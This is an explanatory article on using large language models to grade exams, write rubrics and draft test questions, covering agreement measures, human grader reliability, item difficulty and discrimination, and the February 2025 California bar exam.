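# Exams, rubrics and grading by large language models, and what goes wrong when students grade themselves

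## What exams and rubrics are for, and how grading agreement is measured

Teachers set exams to find out, from a small sample of work, what a student knows or can do. Graders can score a number or a ticked box with an answer key, but derivations, programs and essays need judgement. For these, graders usually work from a rubric, which lists what earns credit, and often from a reference solution, which is a worked correct answer. Teachers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write questions, draft rubrics and score long answers, and students use them to test themselves. An LLM grader takes a question and an answer, usually with a rubric or a reference solution, and returns a score.

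How far to trust that score depends largely on its use. A student practising for a test needs to know what to revise and can tolerate an occasional odd mark. Feedback on a draft has to identify the right fault, but the exact number hardly matters. A grade that counts towards a degree has to be defensible for every student, including on appeal. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade law exams, finds the case for LLM graders strongest for feedback on practice exams. Nagl considers a model plausible as a second reader beside a human examiner, but this use has had little testing, and no study validates grading for credit without an examiner. Regulators are also cautious about grading for credit. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not accept AI as the sole means of awarding marks, and the EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk (Yeadon,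 Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*).

### From the question to a conclusion about the student

Grading a student's understanding takes several steps, and each can introduce a different error. Someone writes a question, a student answers it, a grader compares the answer with a rubric, the points add up to a score, and someone concludes from the score that the student understands the topic. Nagl takes from measurement theory the rule that a score is valid for a given use only when evidence supports each inference in this process.

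An exam question may test too little. A ten-word spelling test, an example from Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), reveals almost nothing about how well a pupil writes. The grader may also misread the answer. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the model misidentified the column a student had marked with a cross and deducted points.

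A rubric may leave out a valid method. In an engineering trial, *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), the researchers based their grading questions on the solution path from the lectures, and the LLM grader could not recognise correct reasoning that took another route. A grader can also misapply a good rubric. In the same trial, a student gave a coefficient as 0.25 at an angle of −90°, which equals the required −j/4. The grader stated that the two were equivalent but marked the answer wrong.

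The remaining step is to infer from the score how well the student understands the subject. This inference can be wrong even when every mark is correct, for instance when a student has memorised the one proof that came up.

The repair depends on which link failed. A better model may read the cross correctly, but it will not add the missing method to a rubric it has been instructed to follow exactly.

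### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an answer gets the same score from different graders, or from the same grader on different occasions. Validity is how well the score supports the conclusion drawn from it, such as "this student understands the topic". A score that changes with the grader cannot support much of a conclusion about the student, so validity requires some reliability, but a score can be reliable without being valid.

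Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run a company that assesses pupils' writing with a mix of human and AI judges, imagine an AI that grades essays only by length. Every copy of this grader would give the same essay the same score every time. But it would also score a weak argument padded to four pages above a strong one in two. Repeat runs would not expose this fault, because they only compare the grader with itself.

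Real graders can also agree with one another and be wrong. Suppose a mechanics rubric reserves four of ten marks for writing down the conservation of energy. Every grader who follows the rubric will deduct those four marks from a student who gets the right answer using Newton's second law. Nagl describes the result as grades that are "consistent and wrong", and warns against reading a smaller spread as success. The warning matters for LLM graders because consistency may be easier to get from them than correctness. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that their AI judges already agree with one another more than human judges do, which counts in the AI judges' favour but doesn't show what they are rewarding.

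### Four measures of agreement

Researchers mostly assess validity by comparing an LLM grader's scores with human scores for the same answers. Four measures are common.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between two sets of scores, ignoring direction. An MAE of 2 means that the two graders typically differ by about two points. Dividing it by the marks available puts a 3-mark question and a 20-mark question on one scale.
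- Spearman's correlation measures rank agreement. It replaces each score by its position in the order and asks how well the two orders match: +1 for the same order, −1 for exactly the reverse. Adding five points to everybody leaves it unchanged.
- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is agreement on an ordered scale, corrected for chance. It squares each disagreement, so that a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and compares the total with what two unrelated graders with the same spreads of scores would produce. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.
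- The intraclass correlation (ICC) can handle many graders at once. Roughly, it is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between graders and random noise.

These measures can give very different results for the same grader. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays with true scores of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a grader who marks them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The mean and spread are exactly right, but the best student gets the lowest mark. The table works through this case and compares it with two other graders.

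| Grader | Scores returned | Mean | MAE | Spearman | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverses the order | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 16 | 4.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Adds three points to everyone | 15, 17, 19, 21, 23 | 19 | 3.0 | +1 | .64 |
| Gives everyone the average | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |

The reversed grader would look accurate to anyone who checked only the class average and the spread, but its MAE of 4.8 is large enough to reveal a problem. The last grader is more worrying because it has the smallest error of the three, yet it cannot tell any essay from any other. An LLM grader that gives marks near the middle will look accurate by MAE for the same reason, so a study that reports only MAE has not shown that its grader recognises quality.

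Rank agreement also misses some errors. Nagl notes that a perfect correlation is compatible with every grade being three points too high, which doesn't matter for a ranking but can change who passes. With a pass mark of 15 in the table, all three graders pass the two students who should fail. Evaluating pass-or-fail decisions therefore requires counting the wrong passes and wrong fails directly.

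Small samples also give imprecise estimates of agreement. A rank correlation of zero on 55 scripts is compatible with a true value from about −.27 to +.27, by the standard formula that Yeadon and colleagues use for their confidence intervals.

### How far human graders agree

All these comparisons take human scores as the standard, so they mean little unless we know how closely qualified human graders agree with each other on the same answers. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that their AI judges pick the same piece of creative writing as a human judge 82 to 83% of the time. Two humans agree with each other only about 85% of the time, so the AI judges come close to human agreement. If the human scores are noisy, no grader can agree with them closely, and close agreement would not prove much.

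The worry that graders are inconsistent is much older than LLMs. Diederich, French and Carlton (*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, 1961) had many judges grade the same student papers, and traced more than half of the variability in the grades to random error or individual judges' personal preferences.

In Klein and Hart's *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), contracts professors at 16 law schools put the same one-hour essay question in their final exams. Each school contributed five answers, and every professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl counts 17 professors and adds that they had no scoring guide. The ICC for a single professor was .58, while the panel's average grade had a reliability of .96.

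Both figures describe the same grades. Averaging cancels the quirks of individual graders. If one grader has reliability r, a standard formula predicts that the mean of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is .96 when r is .58 and k is 17. Klein and Hart read their results as high agreement, but Nagl cites the same .58 as evidence that experts often disagree. The lower figure is the relevant one for a student whose exam is graded by one professor.

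The gap between the two figures can also mislead anyone who compares an LLM with human graders. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, graders with a reliability of .58 correlate at about .58 with each other, but each correlates at about .76 (the square root of .58) with the average of a large panel. An LLM exactly as good as one more professor would therefore correlate at about .76 with the panel average and appear better than the humans. Nagl finds that published comparisons often make this mistake by comparing the model with the mean or majority human grade and the humans with each other. The human grades also have to be independent, because people who grade second agree more with the first grade when they can see it.

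Even the panel's .96 does not establish that the professors rewarded legal skill. Their average grades correlated at .62 with the students' first-year grades, but also at .56 with the length of the answer and at .25 with the quality of the handwriting. A formula using only an answer's length and the student's score on the law school admission test correlated at .68 with the panel's average, slightly better than two laymen who read the essays (.63). Longer answers may contain more law, so the correlation with length does not prove that the professors rewarded length itself. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) found that high-scoring essays had qualities a law teacher would want, such as attention to the major issues and arguments on both sides. They also contained legal jargon, and poor handwriting went with low scores.

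The best evidence on how such disagreement affects individual students is a Munich study, Hufeld's (2024) *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"). Hufeld sent 15 student scripts from a mock exam in administrative law to 23 graders, each of whom marked ten. The graders had the facts of the case and a proposed solution, but Hufeld deliberately gave them no instructions on how to mark. On the German scale of 0 to 18 points, where 4 is the pass mark, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. One script received a 2 from one grader and an 11 from another.

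The 6.47-point gap is between the highest and lowest grades from 15 or 16 graders, so two graders would typically differ by less. The average standard deviation of 1.85 points suggests a difference of about two points between two graders picked at random, which can change the result for a script near the pass mark. Four scripts had failing averages, but 27 of their 61 gradings were passes, some with as many as 7 points. Two other scripts had narrowly passing averages, and 11 of their 31 gradings were fails. One grader gave the lowest grade to two scripts and the highest to a third, so the differences were not simply a matter of some graders being harsher than others.

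Hufeld calculated the ICC separately for three groups of graders and got .62, .86 and .50, with wide margins of error. The study covers one beginners' exam, and Hufeld warns against applying the result to the German state exams, where the graders have more experience.

### False passes and rejected correct answers

The Munich failures included both over-crediting and under-crediting. Over-crediting means giving an answer more than it deserves, and it leads to false passes, in which a student is judged to understand something they do not. Under-crediting means giving an answer less than it deserves. In the clearest case, the grader rejects a correct answer, often because the rubric's author did not foresee it. MAE counts a point wrongly given the same as a point wrongly withheld, although the two errors hurt different people.

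When an exam counts for credit, wrongly rejecting an answer directly harms the student. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) therefore prefers a grader that seldom removes earned points, and regards over-crediting as lenient at worst. The selected grader wrongly withheld credit at 14 of 3,141 answer positions. When scores were converted to grades, 54 of 61 exams received the same grade as under human scoring, four received a better one and three a worse one. German law offers students similar protection. According to Nagl, courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but leave examiners much more room to judge how persuasive it was.

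Over-crediting is worse than lenient when an exam licenses people to practise or ranks them against each other for places, because the undeserved points can harm other people. It is also harder to find than under-crediting. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* proposes returning the corrected exams and letting disadvantaged students complain. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model sometimes awarded points for completely wrong solutions, and that students do not usually complain about those. A department that estimates its error rate from complaints will therefore count mainly under-crediting.

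Complaints only work if the reviewer is willing to overrule the score. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a score labeled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the resulting fairness gap 22% larger, but it made no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

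In practice without stakes, marking a wrong answer right (a false pass) is worse than marking a right answer wrong. A student whose right answer is marked wrong loses time and perhaps confidence but has a reason to look again, whereas a student who receives a false pass stops studying the topic. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), Li, Hsu and colleagues followed students who used an imperfect AI grader on code-explanation exercises, and used causal modelling to infer how each kind of mistake affected their learning. According to Orgill's summary (2026), false passes harmed learning because students were less likely to notice the grader's mistake. Right answers marked wrong harmed only some of the students.

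## Writing exam questions with an LLM

A false pass can start with the question itself. If the answer key is wrong, a student who knows the material loses the mark and a student with the matching misconception gains it. A grader who follows the key will repeat the error for the whole class. LLMs have made drafting quick, so most of the work now lies in checking what they produce. A careful procedure has seven steps:

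1. State what the question should test: the topic, and whether students must recall, apply or analyse.
2. Give the model source material, such as lecture slides and past papers.
3. Generate more questions than the exam needs.
4. Solve each question without looking at the key, then compare the answers.
5. Rewrite or remove questions that are ambiguous or otherwise flawed.
6. Pilot the rest with students.
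7. Keep, revise or discard each question according to the results.

The pilot matters even when the earlier checks go well. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) distinguishes between finding a flaw, improving the question and improving what the exam measures. A reviewer can spot a wrong option that doesn't fit the grammar of the question, and an LLM can fix it, but only students' answers can show whether the fix makes the scores more meaningful.

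### Drafting questions and checking the key

Giving the model source material helps keep questions on topic but does not make them correct. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the questions generated for data science courses did not meet the instructors' objectives. The model made mistakes with negative indices and invented a concept. It also wrote some questions with no correct option, even when given the course materials, and others with more than one defensible answer.

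That rate depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the instructors' standards. It also needs to be compared with the rate for human-written questions, because people write bad questions too. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, experts reviewed both kinds for an emergency medicine exam. They found factual errors in 6% of the AI questions and 4% of the human ones, and item-writing flaws, such as ambiguous information, in 37% and 35%. The gap in difficulty was larger, with 14% of the AI questions at the wrong level for the exam, against 1% of the human ones. The AI questions also tested recall and basic understanding more often, and application and analysis less often, which is a good reason to specify the kind of thinking in step 1.

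Several models can check an answer key with little effort by solving the questions without seeing the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for 73 multiple-choice questions from three existing statistics exams. When at most one model chose the keyed answer, the researchers checked the question by hand. They found two wrong answers in the keys, both for a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One had swapped stratified and simple random sampling.

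The models also did badly on questions with correct keys, because some were hard and others depended on an image or an earlier question. When models disagree with the key, a person should therefore check the question, and the key shouldn't be changed automatically. Their agreement doesn't prove the key is right, since models can share a mistake, and a model that wrote a faulty question may well repeat its error when solving it. Running a program is a better check for a numerical answer. Asking the models to defend each "wrong" option in turn should help find a second correct option, which a simple vote would miss if every model preferred the keyed one.

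### Item difficulty and discrimination

Once students have answered a question, a teacher can summarise how it performed with two numbers. Suppose the teacher divides 20 students by total exam score into the 10 strongest and the 10 weakest. On one question, 8 of the strongest and 4 of the weakest answer correctly.

- Item difficulty is the share of students who answer correctly: (8 + 4) / 20 = 0.6. Despite the name, a higher number means an easier question.
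- Item discrimination is the difference between the two groups: 8/10 − 4/10 = 0.4.

If six students in each group had answered correctly, the difficulty would still be 0.6 but the discrimination would be zero. Many exam boards instead measure discrimination as the correlation between getting the question right and the total score. This is interpreted the same way but has a different scale, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

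A value near zero means that the question does not separate stronger from weaker students. Everyone may have known the answer, everyone may have guessed, or the question may test something unrelated to the rest of the exam. A teacher may still want a question that everyone gets right, to confirm that the class learned something essential. A negative value is more worrying because it means weaker students did better on the question than stronger ones. Common causes are a wrong answer key, a second defensible answer that only stronger students notice, and wording that misleads careful readers.

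Small pilots can only reveal large faults. With ten students in each group, one changed answer moves the discrimination by 0.1, and the 0.4 in the example has a standard error of about 0.2. Discrimination also compares a question only with the total score, so if the whole exam rewards memorised phrases, a question that rewards them will discriminate well.

Studies that put AI and human questions in the same exam have found modest differences on average. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students took a test with both kinds. Mean discrimination was 0.19 for the AI questions and 0.29 for the human ones, and three AI questions had negative values. The five best AI questions nearly matched the five best human ones (0.44 against 0.49), but the five worst AI questions, which a pilot would have caught, were much worse than the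 five worst human ones (−0.07 against 0.11).

Other comparisons found no significant difference in discrimination between AI and human questions. *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* found averages of 0.24 for AI questions and 0.28 for human ones. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* found averages of 0.08 and 0.09, but it compared only 15 AI questions with 14 human ones, so it could have missed a real difference. Faculty wrote the only question that the researchers in that study discarded for negative discrimination. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also found no significant difference, but the AI questions were clearly easier.

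### Predicting difficulty without students

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that piloting questions can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A shortcut is to ask the model how hard its questions are. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) tested this in two data science courses. Two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, wrote 378 questions from lecture content and labelled them Easy, Medium or Hard in equal numbers. The instructors used 311 of the questions in class and collected 7,888 responses from 54 students.

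The labels had a rank correlation of only .06 with the share of students who answered wrongly. The models instead gave harder labels to longer questions and to those containing numbers. No student answered wrongly on about 70% of the questions, so there was little for the labels to predict. But with a correlation this low, many of those questions must still have been labelled Hard.

The ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, allows a much larger study because millions of students take it and the authorities publish difficulty values calculated from their answers. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10. The best rank correlation with the official values was .37. All ten models underestimated the difficulty, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about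 three. Adding a constant to the ratings corrects their average but not their order. A formula that gave every question the average difficulty had a smaller typical error than any of the models, just as a grader can keep its typical error small by giving everyone the average mark. Errors were larger for questions with diagrams or tables, but the models saw only text descriptions of these.

Strong models have a particular problem with difficulty, which a standard formula from test theory makes clear. If a student has ability θ and a question has difficulty b on the same scale, the probability of a correct answer is

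P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

An average student, with θ = 0, has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty b = −1 and a 27% chance on a harder one with b = 1. For a solver with θ = 5, the chances are 99.8% and 98.2%. Because the strong solver gets both right almost every time, its successes are almost no help in predicting which one students will miss. It has to base its difficulty rating on something else, such as the length of the question.

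Asking a strong model to answer "as a typical student" does not solve this. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models simulate 536 students taking a 15-question test on subtracting fractions. With no further guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 from the 536 real students, and 64% of its simulated students got everything right.

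Simulation works better when the prompts describe students of different abilities. Acquaye and colleagues took 631 maths questions from a US national assessment of grades 4, 8 and 12, and prompted ten open models to role-play classes of up to 300 students at four skill levels. They then counted how many simulated students answered each question correctly. The best combination of models reached correlations of .75, .76 and .82 with real success rates in the three grades. When the researchers asked the same models what percentage of students would succeed, the correlations were between −.14 and .14. The models may have seen these public questions in training, but if they had memorised the success rates, asking directly should have worked.

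The three Gemma models in the best-performing combination solved only 72 to 83% of the questions, but they predicted student results better than Qwen and Llama models that solved over 90%. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model that finds the problems hard can more easily imitate a struggling student, while a proficient one has trouble making realistic mistakes. But being weaker at math is not enough, since the predictions of a small Llama model that solved 81% of the questions reached correlations of only .42 to .44.

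Zhou and colleagues got good results from strong models by specifying what each simulated student could not do. They divided fraction subtraction into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and specified which skills each simulated student had and lacked. With these profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty rose from .24 to .86 for Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on. It reached .90 when the mix of profiles matched the real students, but that required the real students' answers, which nobody has for a new question. Weaker models gained less. The evidence comes from one well-studied 15-question test, and many subjects do not divide so neatly into skills.

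Discrimination is even harder to predict. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models, each with four prompts, to predict the discrimination of 793 questions from Cambridge English reading tests. Among questions for the same level of English, the median rank correlation between the predictions and values from real students was .01, and the highest of the 168 correlations was .17. Treating the models as test-takers and calculating discrimination from their answers raised the correlation to .23, which Chen and colleagues still consider too weak for calibrating questions. Most of that signal came from differences between models, and little came from prompts telling a model to act as a weak or strong student.

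Simulated students also often choose different wrong answers from real students. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, the two groups' most popular incorrect option matched for 31 to 47% of questions. Guessing among the three incorrect options of a four-option question would match about a third of the time. Before a pilot, simulation can sort a large pool of questions roughly from easy to hard and flag those that look unsuitable for the class. It can't yet show which misconceptions the wrong options will reveal, or which questions will separate students who understand from those who don't.

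### Variants of one problem

Some teachers want many versions of the same problem, so students can practise on an open bank and then receive a random version in the exam. This is fair only if the versions are equally hard. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, generated 666 problems in 29 banks for introductory mechanics. The problems in a bank are "isomorphic", meaning they test the same concepts and have the same solution structure but differ in setting and numbers.

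The researchers started from a template problem and separated what could vary freely from what needed strict limits. In one bank, someone drags or pushes an object across a rough surface at constant speed. A first prompt produced settings, such as a horse pulling a sledge over snow. The next had the model choose plausible values and run Python code to calculate the force. For a pull at an upward angle θ, this is

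F = μmg / (cos θ + μ sin θ),

where μ is the coefficient of friction, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The code also checked that the force was positive and realistic. This check matters because, for a downward push, the plus sign becomes a minus. At 60° with μ = 0.73 the formula then gives a negative force, which means that no push at that angle, however hard, can keep the object moving. Further prompts chose the unknown quantity, wrote the problem and its solution, and exported both. An LLM verified the finished problems, and at least one physics lecturer reviewed each bank.

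Liu and colleagues used 20 of the banks in three midterm exams in a course with over 220 students. In 15 banks, a statistical test found no significant difference in difficulty between versions. But most versions had only 5 to 20 answers, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. One of these 15 banks had 48 versions and 242 students, or about five answers per version. Its success rates had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across versions, and chance alone would produce about 21.

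The researchers also had 17 open models solve the problems, to see whether this could have exposed uneven banks before the exam. Of the 13 banks with both model and student results, three were uneven for students. The model results pointed to two of these, and to two others that the student data did not confirm.

The models' mistakes were often more useful than their overall verdict. In one problem, a boat drifts into an elastic net, and a model left out the water's continued slowing of the boat while the net stretches. Students also did badly on this version, which had a hidden extra step that most other versions lacked. Another problem had a stunt performer fall 15 metres onto a crash mat without saying whether the height was measured from the ground or the mat. Students asked about this during the exam, and the instructor had to clarify it for everyone. The lecturer's review had missed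 the ambiguity, but the models' low success rate on this version would have pointed to it.

### The California bar exam of February 2025

The State Bar of California used AI-drafted questions in an exam that decided who could practise law in the state. The State Bar describes this in its *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025. Of the exam's 200 multiple-choice questions, the test-preparation company Kaplan wrote 117, the State Bar took 54 from its question bank for first-year law students, and ChatGPT drafted 29.

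The problems began at step 1. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) reports that the contract with Kaplan did not list the topics within each subject, and that staff noticed the gaps only in October 2024. They asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's consultant on exam statistics, to fill them. ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics and used them to draft questions with ChatGPT. It then edited the drafts for structure but did not check them for accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers.

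Panels of lawyers and law teachers reviewed all the questions without knowing their origin. The company that ran these panels, ACS, had also drafted questions and later analysed how the questions performed. One expert was responsible for checking the law in all seven subjects. The Auditor found that 23 questions had not gone through his first review. His final review covered all 200, but it came twelve days before the exam, too late for corrections. Only 35 of the 200 questions had been tried out on test-takers.

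The table combines the State Bar's figures with the count of flagged questions from the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026). The last row is calculated from the values for individual questions in the State Bar's filing.

| | ChatGPT (via ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
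| Questions in the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Flagged for performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Scored | 23 | 100 | 48 |
| Mean discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Mean discrimination, all questions | 0.13 | about 0.18 | about 0.18 |

The State Bar reported averages only for scored questions, after removing every question with negative discrimination, and on those averages the three sources look similar. When the unscored questions are included, the AI questions did clearly worse, even though a larger share of them had survived the trial (11 of 29, against 24 of Kaplan's 117). But there were only 29 AI questions, and nearly half covered criminal law and procedure. The rushed drafting and the choice of topics may explain part of the difference.

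In three of the six AI-written questions with negative discrimination, more test-takers chose a particular "wrong" option than the keyed answer. On one criminal law question, 34% chose the keyed answer and 50% chose one other option, and those who chose the keyed answer tended to have lower overall scores. A wrong key or a second defensible answer would produce this pattern, but a common misconception could too, and these figures aren't enough to tell which was the cause.

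The expert did not single out these questions in his final review. The six exam questions he identified as possibly inaccurate in law all came from Kaplan or the first-year bank, according to the State Bar's tables. Legal review and student data evidently revealed different faults. The panels had raised issues with 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar eventually left unscored, whereas the expert had seen 25 of the 29 in his first review and approved them all after revisions.

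Leaving out the 29 questions raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from .87 to .89. The State Bar still scored some flagged questions, including seven AI questions, to cover the required topics. The national bar exam avoids this problem by including 25 unscored questions in each sitting to pilot every question before it counts.

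## Writing the rubric

A written answer can be partly right, or right for the wrong reason. In a rubric, the examiner decides in advance how much credit such answers get. Examiners usually start from a reference solution, which shows one correct answer in full but doesn't show which parts of it matter.

### From a reference solution to a rubric

The following example is an invented question from an introductory statistics exam, worth six points with a pass mark of three. "A disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of those who have it and gives a false positive for 9% of those who do not. A person chosen at random tests positive. How likely is this person to have the disease, and why is the answer so far from 90%?"

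The reference solution uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. Of those 100, 90 test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 people without the disease. So 90 of the 981 people who test positive, or 9.2%, have the disease. The figure is low because healthy people so outnumber sick people that most positive results are false.

The examiner first has to choose whether to credit the reasoning or the result. If all six points go to "9.2%", a student who copied the number passes and a student who made one arithmetic slip fails. Nagl recommends crediting reasoning, because giving points for results alone rewards guessing. The rubric below gives only one point for the number.

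| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| A. Finds how many people have the disease and test positive (90 in 10,000) | 1 |
| B. Finds how many healthy people test positive (891 in 10,000) | 1 |
| C. Divides the true positives by all the positives | 2 |
| D. Reaches the number that follows from the student's own figures | 1 |
| E. Explains that most positive results come from the much larger healthy group | 1 |
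| Fatal error: treats 9.2% as the share of ill people who test positive | At most 2 in total |

Criterion D covers carried-forward errors. A student who takes 9% of all 10,000 people gets 900 false alarms instead of 891, and a final answer of 9.1%. This student loses the point for B but keeps the points for C and D. The law requires this in German exams, since according to Nagl an examiner may not count the same error twice.

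The last row is for a student who has memorised the formula. Suppose the student correctly calculates 9.2% and adds, "so the test misses more than 90% of the people who are ill". The student has misinterpreted the number, but the answer still earns the points for A to D, five out of six, and would be a false pass without the cap.

The rubric also omits a valid method. Another student might start from odds of 1 to 99 and multiply by 10, because a positive result is ten times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one. This gives odds of 10 to 99, which is again a probability of 9.2%. The student never finds A or B, so a grader who follows the table will take at least two points from a perfect answer.

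An LLM grader should return a verdict for each criterion and leave the total to a program. In a 2024 study of a thermodynamics exam, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, caught GPT-4 awarding 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points and reporting a total of 11.5 instead of 11. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but a line of code costs nothing, and it applies the cap the same way to everyone:

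total = A + B + C + D + E, or the smaller of that sum and 2 if the answer contains the fatal error.

Examiners often leave things out of a rubric that seem obvious to them. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) describes a rubric that gave half a point for the correct shape of a diagram without stating which way the lines should curve. The LLM grader gave the half point to diagrams that curved the wrong way. After the researchers spelled out the physical conditions, the grader stopped making this mistake in the cases they had found. They had rewritten the rubric with those cases in mind, so it might not work as well on new answers. They advise stating the conditions for each mark, the common deductions, the acceptable alternatives and the rules for carried-forward errors before AI grading begins.

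### Generic or task-specific criteria

The disease rubric only works for one question. A generic rubric can be reused because it scores the same qualities every time. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law cases, has a 100-point scheme of this type, with up to 20 points for a correct result and up to 10 for setting the right priorities. The grader also gets a reference solution.

According to Nagl, who helped build the benchmark, this grader's scores correlated at .76 with the average of three human reviewers. A single reviewer had a reliability of .63, so a fourth reviewer's scores would be expected to correlate with that average at about .73. This suggests that generic criteria can work when a reference solution supplies the content, though the comparison covered only 45 answers. When older open models graded German criminal-law cases with neither a solution nor a rubric, the correlations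 were near zero.

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) measured what a task-specific rubric adds to a sample solution. In the study, 27 models graded 71 take-home scripts in criminal law and 16 scripts from a timed mock exam in public law. Each model graded every script with a bare prompt, with a sample solution, with a rubric, and with both the solution and the rubric. All but the bare prompt also included task instructions. The table gives the models' agreement with the human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and averaged over three runs.

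| Model and exam | Bare prompt | Solution | Rubric | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, public law | .58 | .79 | .85 | .91 |
| GPT-5, criminal law | .31 | .39 | .56 | .60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | .57 | .68 | .86 | .88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | .16 | .43 | .48 | .57 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | .60 | .47 | .40 | .36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | .18 | .15 | .15 | .09 |

For GPT-5, adding the rubric to the sample solution raised agreement from .79 to .91 in public law and from .39 to .60 in criminal law. This makes sense because a sample solution shows a perfect answer but not how many points a partly correct one should get. Nagl reports that a point scheme also narrowed the spread between human graders of the same public-law exam, from 5.25 points to 2.94.

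Human assistants with the rubric also agreed with the public-law instructor at .91, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5 grades as well as they do, because there were only 16 scripts and the instructor who set the reference grades also wrote the rubric. The criminal-law result is better evidence that rubrics help, because a legal expert wrote that rubric for the study and the original graders had worked from the sample solution. Agreement was still much lower than in public law, perhaps because the criminal-law scripts were over four times as long and the case was more open-ended.

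GPT-5.1 did worse with the rubric than with the bare prompt, and worst with both documents. The same pattern appeared in both exams, so the small public-law sample probably doesn't explain it. GPT-5-mini also agreed less with the human grades when it had both documents than when it had only the rubric. A rubric that works with one model may therefore fail with its successor, and an examiner who changes models should test the new one on scripts that people have already graded.

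### How fine the scale should be

Once the criteria exist, the examiner has to decide whether each allows partial credit. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on grading short answers to science questions. With two labels, correct and incorrect, the model matched the human label 76% of the time. With five labels, which separated partly correct answers from contradictory and irrelevant ones, it matched 57%. Kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, fell from .51 to .34.

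A coarser scale raises agreement partly by discarding information, so higher agreement is a weaker argument for yes-or-no criteria than it looks. Suppose a teacher gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 9 points out of ten, and an LLM grader gives them 4, 3, 8 and 7. The two never give the same score. With a pass mark of 5, they agree on all four results, but neither has become a better judge, and they still disagree about which failing answer is worse and which passing answer is better. Kappa does not solve this problem, because it corrects for chance agreement and not for disagreements that the scale has hidden.

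Some of this probably happened in Deng and colleagues' study. Their model often labelled irrelevant answers as partly correct, which is no longer a mistake if both kinds of answer count as incorrect. But its most common mistake was confusing partly correct answers with correct ones, which is still a mistake with only two labels.

Yes-or-no criteria are still a good default when a step is either there or not, like A and B in the disease rubric. If students often half complete a step, splitting it into two yes-or-no criteria records the partial work that a single criterion would miss. Nagl also recommends separate labels for "not met", "not applicable" and "uncertain", so that the examiner can find the answers the grader couldn't handle. In Kortemeyer and colleagues' study, human graders gave all or none of the points for each step, but GPT-4 graded less arbitrarily when it could award fractions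 such as 0.4.

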